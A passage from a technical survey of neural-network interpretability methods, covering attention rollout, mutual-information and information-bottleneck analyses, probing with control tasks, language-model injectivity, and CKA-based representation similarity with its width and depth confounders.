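|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 and 1.2 |
| −1 | 1 and −1 |

The rollout is the same in all three cases because the attention weights are the same. But with a factor of 0.1, the layer barely changes the tokens, and with a factor of −1, it removes what they had in common, leaving only their difference.

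Herasimchyk and colleagues tested how much the fixed ½ matters in language models. They estimated each layer's mixing weight from its activations and compared this adjusted rollout with the measured influence of tokens at each position. They measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one profile into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 for the adjusted rollout. Rollout with the fixed ½ did about as badly as attention alone. The measured influence was usually spread widely, often with more weight at both ends of the prompt than in the middle. These profiles are averages over many texts, so the result supports using the adjusted rollout to describe position bias but not to explain a single answer.

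### Rollout as a description of attention flow

Identical rows are harmless if the analyst needs only one of them. Many classifiers make their prediction from a single added token, and its row can still rank the input tokens well. Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the rollout rose steadily from 0.32 at the first layer to 0.71 at the last, although each further multiplication can only bring the rows closer together. For the last layer's raw attention weights, the correlation was 0.29.

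The evidence from a larger model is much weaker. In a DistilBERT model (a compressed version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Training can also change the shared row. In the study by Biccari and colleagues, the total difference between the shared row and a uniform row was about 0.018 in randomly initialised models and 0.13 to 0.16 in trained ones. Moving weight from one feature to another counts twice in this total, so training shifted the equivalent of about 7% of the weight. The six features with the most weight overlapped by 50–78% on average with the top six from a gradient-based attribution method, compared with about 8% expected from random choices. Over all 72 features, however, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. These results suggest that the top of the ranking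 reflects something the models use, but they come from only one group of patients and three training runs per depth.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, deliberately compute a shared row. They treat one attention matrix as the transition probabilities of a random walk between tokens and apply it repeatedly until the distribution stops changing. The resulting distribution, TokenRank, measures a token's overall importance the way Google's PageRank measures a web page's. Averaging the matrix with the identity, as rollout does, slows convergence but doesn't change the final distribution.

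TokenRank was tested by masking image tokens from most to least important and tracking the model's accuracy, where a smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. For DINOv2, the area was 0.64 with TokenRank, 0.71 with the attention matrix's column sums and 0.89 when tokens were masked at random. For supervised vision transformers, TokenRank scored 0.26, barely better than column sums at 0.27. Both were far better than random masking, which scored 0.79, so a ranking shared by all output tokens can identify inputs that matter to the network.

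No version of rollout can explain why a network preferred one class to another, because the calculation does not use the logits. Rollout therefore produces the same map for "cat" and "dog". Saliency methods whose backward products approach rank one also produce nearly the same map for different classes. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients and relevance scores to make the map specific to a class. In a comparison by Erel and colleagues, this method separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photos with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for rollout and 67.8% for raw attention. Maps score well on this test if they cover the labelled object, so rollout can do fairly well without any information about the network's choice of class.

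## Mutual information between inputs, layers and labels

Mutual information captures every route by which an input affects a layer, whatever form the connection takes, whereas attention rollout follows only one. Because it is so general, mutual information also counts differences between activations that are far too small for a later layer to use. In many networks, this fixes its value before training begins.

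### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value. With n equally likely values it equals log₂ n bits. The mutual information between X and a layer's activations T is the drop in entropy from learning T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

Here H(X|T) is the average entropy of X once T is known. Suppose X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so H(X) is 2 bits. The label Y records whether X is above 2.

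| Layer | Outputs for X = 1, 2, 3, 4 | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2X + 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| T = ReLU(X − 2) | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| T = ReLU(X − 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

The layer ReLU(X − 2) loses half a bit of information about the input but none about the label. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, good layers keep I(Y;T) high while making I(X;T) small, as this one does.

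### Fitting and compression

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) plotted each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;T) on the vertical, and tracked the points during training. The main example was a small network that sorted 12-bit strings into two classes, using tanh activations, which flatten out at −1 and 1. The points first rose quickly, as the layers gained information about the label, and then drifted left for much longer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted this as a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, in which the network discards irrelevant detail about the input, and they linked compression to good performance on new data.

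*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) soon disputed this, finding that the paths depended mainly on the activation function. Tanh networks showed compression, but ReLU networks that performed about as well did not.

### Why the exact values cannot move

In a network without internal randomness, the input X determines a layer's activations T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). If no two inputs produce the same activations, T also determines X, and I(X;T) equals H(X). For example, if the inputs are the 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, the mutual information is 12 bits at every layer that keeps them distinct, whatever the weights.

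A single neuron is enough to keep the 12-bit input strings distinct. Two different strings x and x′ give the same weighted sum only if w · (x − x′) = 0. For each pair, the weights that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane. There are finitely many pairs, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid all the hyperplanes with probability one. With the weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2048, for example, the weighted sum is a different integer from 0 to 4,095 for each string. Applying tanh brings these numbers closer together but, in exact arithmetic, never makes two of them equal.

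The vertical coordinate is also constant. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* notes that I(Y;T) equals I(X;Y) when the inputs are discrete and the layers keep them distinct. With exact values, every layer would therefore sit at the same point of the plane throughout training. An untrained network already has all the available information about the label, so there is no fitting phase either.

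For continuous inputs, the exact value is usually infinite. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, sorting it into 2ᵏ equal bins reveals k bits, and k has no upper limit. Multiplying X by 0.001 doesn't help, because smaller bins recover the same bits. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weight matrices under two conditions:

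- Part of the input distribution has a density that is continuous on a compact set.
- The activation function either has a continuous, strictly positive derivative, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or never shrinks or stretches distances by more than fixed factors, as with leaky ReLU.

The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLUs, because they map a whole range of inputs to zero. Even so, the information is finite only if the layer's output takes discrete values. If X is uniform between 0 and 4, ReLU(X − 2) maps half the inputs to zero, but its output varies continuously over the other half, so the information is still infinite. If X instead lies between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, with equal probability, ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X − 3) is 0 for the lower group and 2 for the upper one, which gives exactly 1 bit. Moving the two thresholds slightly into the gap between the groups still gives 1 bit. Amjad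 and Geiger point out that such a step-like quantity has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimise it.

Rounding and noise are the other exceptions. Double-precision arithmetic rounds both tanh(20) and tanh(21) to 1, so a strongly saturated layer can merge inputs that exact arithmetic would keep distinct. If the network contains random noise, H(T|X) is no longer zero and the argument fails.

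### What the binned estimates measured

The published curves changed because researchers estimated mutual information by dividing each neuron's range into bins and treating activations in the same bins as equal. A simple example is one neuron, T = tanh(wX), with four equally likely inputs: −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Weight w | Outputs | Exact I(X;T) | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
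| 0.1 | −0.29, −0.10, 0.10, 0.29 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.91, −0.46, 0.46, 0.91 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | −0.99999997, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999997 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the exact information never changes, but the coarse estimate rises and then falls because the outputs first spread out and then bunch up near the limits of the tanh. A ReLU has no upper limit, which helps explain why Saxe and colleagues saw no compression with ReLUs.

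Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on the original 12-digit task with several bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves flattened and converged to the entropy of the input. The coarse estimates reflected clustering, as representations of inputs from the same class moved together until they shared bins. This clustering is a real effect of training, and the binned score can be a useful way to track it if labeled as a measure of clustering rather than mutual information.

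In wide layers, even coarse bins fail to show clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per neuron on a network that classifies handwritten digits. A layer of 128 neurons then has 2¹²⁸ cells, and almost every one of their 10,000 images fell into a cell of its own. The estimated mutual information between the input and each layer therefore stayed close to log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits throughout training, a value determined by the sample size. Binning neurons one at a time did reveal a gradual decrease.

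Goldfeld and colleagues also built networks for which mutual information is finite and depends on the weights, by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The digit network made 50 errors on average when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as without noise, and 2,200 when it was 0.5. In a noisy tanh network on the 12-digit task, compression occurred and followed the clustering of the activations. But when they kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most saturation, compression almost disappeared and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. This is decent evidence that networks don't need compression to generalise, though it comes from a very small network.

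The result still depends on the amount of noise. In a one-neuron example, the information rose and then fell under weak noise but only rose under strong noise, which blurred the inputs of one class together from the start. If an analyst adds noise only for the measurement, the amount is as arbitrary as a bin width.

Even with noise, the layers of an accurate network barely differ in I(Y;T), the vertical axis, though they can differ in how much they compress the input. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) considers tasks in which each input has a single correct label. If a network predicts the label accurately, its last layer must contain nearly all of the label's entropy, H(Y), and every earlier layer must contain at least as much, since later layers cannot add information about the label. For ten equally likely digits, H(Y)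 is 3.32 bits. With an error rate of 1%, I(Y;T) must be between 3.21 and 3.32 bits in every layer, by Fano's inequality.

### Probing a sentence encoder

Language researchers met the same identity when they asked what probes measure. A typical probe predicts a word's part of speech from the vector that an encoder such as BERT computes for it. Context matters for this task: "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb elsewhere. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that probing should estimate the mutual information between the label Y and the representation R. A probe that predicts probabilities gives a lower bound,

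I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss in bits),

and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes.

If BERT gives every sentence different vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about the part-of-speech labels Y as the sentence S itself. Processing S cannot add information about Y, so I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)). Because the vectors are distinct, some function recovers S from them, and that function cannot add information either, so I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;S). A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable parts of speech are from English text, and its result would be the same for any other encoder that keeps sentences distinct, including one with random weights.

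### What the injectivity proofs add

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors are distinct. They argued that two vectors are vanishingly unlikely to coincide, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This is plausible but isn't a proof, because parts of a transformer systematically merge vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, maps x and 2x to the same vector.

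*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of injectivity, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, for decoder-only transformers, which are the language models with a causal mask. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final-token vectors as a function of the model's weights.

1. With smooth activations such as GELU, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.
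2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. For any two prompts, one can choose weights that separate them, so the function is not zero everywhere.
4. Random initial weights therefore miss the bad set with probability one. A step of gradient descent can bend and stretch the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume into that set, so training preserves the result.

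The guarantee covers prompts up to a fixed length and any finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails, for example, if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

For probing, the theorem replaces an assumption with a proof, but it covers decoder-only models, whereas BERT reads in both directions. A decoder-only model's causal mask hides later words, so "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love is kind", and Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every word's vector is unique to its sentence is false for these models. Regardless of what the model learned, the final token's vector still contains as much information about any label as the whole prompt, and an earlier token's vector contains as much as the text up to that point.

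Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not missing information. The same theorem already holds at initialisation, so a successful probe is not evidence that training put the information there.

Experiments agree with the theory. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no tested model gave two prompts the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Another experiment reconstructed prompts from GPT-2 Small's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until the model produced a matching vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The method needs a copy of the model and the vectors at every position, so it shows that the text is recoverable in principle, but not that a later layer could read it easily.

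The proof uses exact real numbers, and ReLUs and low-precision training fall outside its assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested whether rounding makes prompts collide. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no prompts collided at the usual 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding weights only changes the function the model computes, while rounding activations merges nearby vectors directly.

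Even these collisions would barely affect mutual information. If 100,000 equally likely prompts included 1,713 separate colliding pairs, each pair would reduce the mutual information by 2/100,000 of a bit, and it would fall from 16.61 to 16.58 bits.

### Control tasks and small probes

Researchers who use probes usually care less about whether information is present than about how easily a probe can extract it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for whether a probe has learned the task itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as a pronoun, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They applied the test to the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates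 BERT.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence of linguistic structure in ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not help.

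Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task rewards probes for memorising poorly, although memory is part of knowing a language. They also give the best possible solution to the task, which requires no learned parameters. It looks up each word's label in the training data and guesses the most common label for words that don't appear there. The highest possible accuracy therefore depends only on the vocabulary of the two datasets and the label frequencies.

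Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, doesn't measure a difference in information. Each random label is a function of the word, and the word can be recovered from the vector, so the vector contains complete information about the random labels and at most complete information about the real ones. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that queries the model through a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Control tasks with random labels are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and they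 do show how much a given probe can memorise from a given amount of data.

### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues wanted a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and said that none existed, except possibly in 2020 work by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues define usable information, relative to a chosen family of probes, as the lowest average loss the family can reach without seeing the representation minus the lowest it can reach with it. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input.

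Suppose the input is two random binary digits, a and b, and the label is 1 if they differ. The digits determine the label, so the mutual information between input and label is 1 bit. No straight line separates the two classes, and the best prediction of a linear probe with a logistic output is 50% for every input, so the probe extracts none of this information. If a layer keeps a and b and also computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1), the label equals a + b − 2c. A linear probe on that layer can then extract the full bit, even though the mutual information with the label is still 1 bit.

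Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, and chose the best of 50 probes for each estimate. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which the probes left 0.39 unexplained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Turkish, they left 0.23 bits unexplained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. BERT's vector determines the word, so its mutual information with the label cannot be lower than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. The Turkish numbers are wrong as estimates of mutual information, but they are reasonable evidence that fastText's vectors were easier for these probes to use.

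BERT scored higher on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it scored higher in all eleven, by at most 12% of the label's entropy. These figures depend on the encoder, the family of probes and the training set. If the family includes every possible function and the data are unlimited, usable information equals mutual information, and all encoders that keep sentences distinct get the same score.

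## Similarity scores between wide representations

Mutual information is the same for all layers that keep their inputs distinct, because invertible transformations don't change it. Scores that compare two networks are usually invariant only to a smaller set of transformations, such as invertible linear maps or rotations. But when layers are wide and examples are few, these scores can also depend more on the layer width and number of examples than on what the networks learned.

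Researchers use similarity scores to ask whether networks trained from different random weights learn the same features, which layers of two architectures correspond, and how closely a network's activations resemble recordings from a brain. The scores compare two tables, X and Y, with one row for each of n examples and one column for each neuron. Both tables must use the same examples, but they can have different numbers of columns. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean.

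### Canonical correlations and kernel alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats this among sums uncorrelated with those already found, until the narrower table has no directions left. A common CCA score is the average of the squared correlations.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from pairs of examples. The table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows in X, so an entry is large when the first network represents two examples alike. L = YYᵀ does the same for the second network. CKA is the cosine similarity of K and L, treated as two long lists of numbers:

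CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two networks with two neurons each process four photos.

| Photo | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Cat outdoors | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Dog indoors | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Dog outdoors | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

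Rescaling the two neurons turns A's activations into B's, so both canonical correlations and the CCA score are 1. CKA is only 0.22, because A mainly separates the photos by animal and B mainly by setting.

There is a good argument for ignoring such differences, since the next layer can undo any invertible linear map and the two networks could therefore give identical outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem for a family of models that includes language models and ordinary classifiers. If two such models give exactly the same output probabilities, and their final vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. But such a map may not exist when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose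 outputs are arbitrarily close, although no linear map relates their vectors.

Kornblith and colleagues object that training depends on the scale of each direction, which CCA discards. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different random weights end up with similar large principal components.

### Layers at least as wide as the dataset

Kornblith and colleagues proved that similarity scores unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, cannot distinguish layers at least as wide as the number of examples. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two layers, each with p columns and n linearly independent rows, which requires p ≥ n. Then XA = Y for some invertible matrix A. Since the score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for any other table Z, it follows that s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

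1. If p = n, both tables are square and invertible. The matrix A = X⁻¹Y is then invertible too, and XA = Y.
2. If p > n, add p − n rows to X that are perpendicular to its existing rows and independent of one another, and do the same for Y. The enlarged tables X′ and Y′ are square and invertible.
3. Set A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.
4. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

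Suppose two pictures produce the activations (1, 1) and (0, 1) in one network and (2, 0) and (1, 3) in another. The matrix with rows (1, −3) and (1, 3) turns the first pair into the second, and such a matrix exists for any other choice of independent activations.

Subtracting the column means removes one dimension, so CCA normally gives n − 1 perfect correlations once both tables have at least n − 1 columns, whatever the networks learned. Some versions of the score divide the total by the width d instead of the number of correlations, which gives (n − 1)/d, a value that also depends only on the tables' sizes.

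Unrelated tables also get nonzero CCA scores in narrower layers. Their expected average squared canonical correlation is p₂/(n − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider table and n is the number of examples. With 500 neurons and 1,001 examples, this is 0.5.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for CCA with squared correlations and 1.4% for CCA with plain ones. In transformers, where all layers had the same width and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, every score did much better than chance. For activations taken at one point within each layer, CCA reached 95.3% and linear CKA 86.0%. CCA can therefore work well when examples greatly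 outnumber neurons.

### CKA between unrelated representations

The theorem does not apply to CKA, because CKA is invariant only to rotations, reflections and a common rescaling. But CKA between unrelated representations still rises with their width. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder. Its size is easy to derive when X and Y each contain d columns of independent standard normal numbers.

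1. Each entry of XᵀY/(n − 1) is the sample covariance of two unrelated neurons. It is zero on average, but its expected square is 1/(n − 1).
2. There are d² such entries, so their squares are expected to sum to d²/(n − 1). Gröger and colleagues call this sum the null interaction energy, and prove that it is d₁d₂/(n − 1) for widths d₁ and d₂.
3. The matrix XᵀX/(n − 1) has d sample variances on its diagonal, each with an expected square of 1 + 2/(n − 1). The other d(d − 1) entries have an expected square of 1/(n − 1). The total is d(n + d)/(n − 1), and the same holds for Y.
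4. CKA is the sum from step 2 divided by the total from step 3, which gives d/(n + d).

Dividing one average by another gives only an approximation to the average score, but a close one at these sizes.

| Width d | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

This happens because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Each example has a large dot product with itself and a small one with every other example, so K and L are both close to multiples of the identity matrix. CKA then scores the two tables as similar.

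The effect persists even when the representations are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share half of their variance, for which the true CKA is 0.25. If the number of examples stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. This casts some doubt on an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CKA between networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider, since part of that rise could come from width alone. Width cannot fully explain the high scores, however, because Kornblith and colleagues also found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks.

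The figure of 0.80 is for neurons that vary independently and equally, which real neurons do not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for any two tables. If an analyst randomly shuffles the rows of Y, so that each example in X is paired with an arbitrary one in Y, the average CKA over all shuffles is

√(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It measures the effective dimension, which equals the number of directions if all have the same variance and is close to 1 if one has nearly all of it. For the four photos, PR is 1.22 in both networks, so random pairings score 0.41 on average, almost twice the 0.22 for the correct pairing. With 1,000 examples, a layer of 4,096 neurons with an effective dimension of 20 would have a random-pairing baseline of 0.02.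 The baseline depends partly on learned activations, so it cannot be calculated from the architecture alone.

### Removing the diagonal

The inflation comes from comparing each example with itself, so one repair is to leave those comparisons out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero. It then replaces the sum ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ with an unbiased estimate,

[ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S_K S_L/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σ rᵢtᵢ] / (n(n − 3)),

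where rᵢ and tᵢ are the sums of row i in K and L, and S_K and S_L are the sums of all entries. The two norms in the denominator of CKA get the same treatment. The result can be negative, and Shi and colleagues prove that its average over random pairings is exactly zero.

The correction matters most in neuroscience, where recordings have many measurements and few examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two image classifiers with brain recordings of people viewing the same images. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. Correctly paired data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data for brain scans (fMRI), and no higher for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for random data, shuffled data and correctly paired MEG data, and slightly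 positive for correctly paired fMRI data. Without the shuffled comparison, a researcher could have concluded from ordinary CKA that both classifiers process images much as the brain does.

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a representation raised uncorrected CKA, because noise spreads the variance over more directions. It did not raise debiased CKA.

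### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap is the share of k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. For unrelated representations of n examples, its baseline is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width because the score uses only the ranking of distances. With ten neighbours and 1,024 examples, unrelated representations share about 1% of their neighbours whether they have 256 neurons or 4,096. Between the same two widths, CKA for unrelated isotropic Gaussian representations would rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

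This makes overlap scores easier to compare between small and large models. But the scores ignore how far away the neighbours are, so two representations can have perfect overlap even if their neighbour distances are quite different.

### The best of many layer pairs

Analysts rarely know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. More pairs give chance more opportunities to produce a high score, which Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder. They prove that if each unrelated pair has mean μ and its upper tail falls off at least as fast as a normal distribution's with spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

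μ + 3σ√(log M).

The bound holds even if the pairs depend on one another. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the maximum is above the mean by about one standard deviation with 4 pairs and about four with 16,384.

Searching for the maximum score across layers inflates it by an amount that depends on σ, the score's standard deviation over random pairings, which is often small. For debiased CKA, σ is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 with 1,024 examples, so four standard deviations add less than 0.006. The effect is larger with ordinary CKA because layers have different baselines. The search then favours layers with a high effective dimension, and a deeper model may have more of them.

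### Calibration with shuffled pairings

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score and needs no formula for the baseline.

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at least 200 times and compute the score each time.
3. Put all the scores together, including s, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%.
4. Report (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or zero if s is below τ, where s_max is the highest possible score.

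The shuffled scores also provide a permutation p-value. Identical representations still score 1 after calibration, and unrelated ones get a positive score at most 5% of the time. Suppose CKA is 0.85. If the threshold is 0.81, as it might be for very wide layers and 1,000 examples, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19 = 0.21. If more examples lower the threshold to 0.30, the same CKA gives a calibrated score of 0.55/0.70 = 0.79.

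An analyst who reports the maximum score over layer pairs needs to compute the same maximum for each shuffle. Each shuffle applies one random order to all layers of the second model, and the analyst sets the threshold from the resulting maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result does not work, because the maximum still rises with the number of layers.

In simulations with Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, calibration removed the effects of both width and depth. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The guarantee requires interchangeable examples, so if several pictures show the same object, the shuffles must keep those pictures together. Shuffling tests only whether the two representations are related. A high calibrated score doesn't show that training created the relationship, because two untrained networks could both preserve similarities already present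 in their inputs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections affect the prominent claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The paper's main evidence is that vision and language models measure the distances between examples in more similar ways as the models get larger. In the test, a vision model processes 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, a language model processes their captions, and a similarity score compares the two sets of activations.

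Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of examples ranged from 0.19 to 8, where the baseline for isotropic noise is 0.89. They took the maximum over layers, as in the original study, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
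|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The scores that depend on all distances lost much or all of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept it. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score, which shows some global agreement, but there was little evidence that this agreement grows with capability. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances fell from nearly 1 to about zero. The models therefore agreed on which examples are close but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement, since full convergence would imply local convergence.

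Calibration weakens the broader conclusion that whole representations are converging, but it does not invalidate the original study's main measurement. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out, Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap because they had found only a weak trend with CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between similarity and performance as limited to the overlap score.

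### Objections to the local and global conclusions

Shi and colleagues argue that global convergence remains an open question, because calibrating a maximum can itself remove a trend. The threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small language model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.34 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.18, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one, even if its best-matching layers have a low baseline.

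They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models.

| Family | Maximum over layers, raw | Maximum over layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. With fixed layers compared instead, either in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This is a strong reason not to treat the lost trend as proof that global convergence is absent. It is weaker evidence that convergence occurs, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. Preprocessing also affects the trends. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, omitting the step that clips extreme activations changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and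 the neighbour overlap trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

The two studies' results for debiased CKA also conflict. Its baseline is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect it, and Shi and colleagues found that its trends changed by at most 0.06. That is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues reported, although the two groups measured trends differently.

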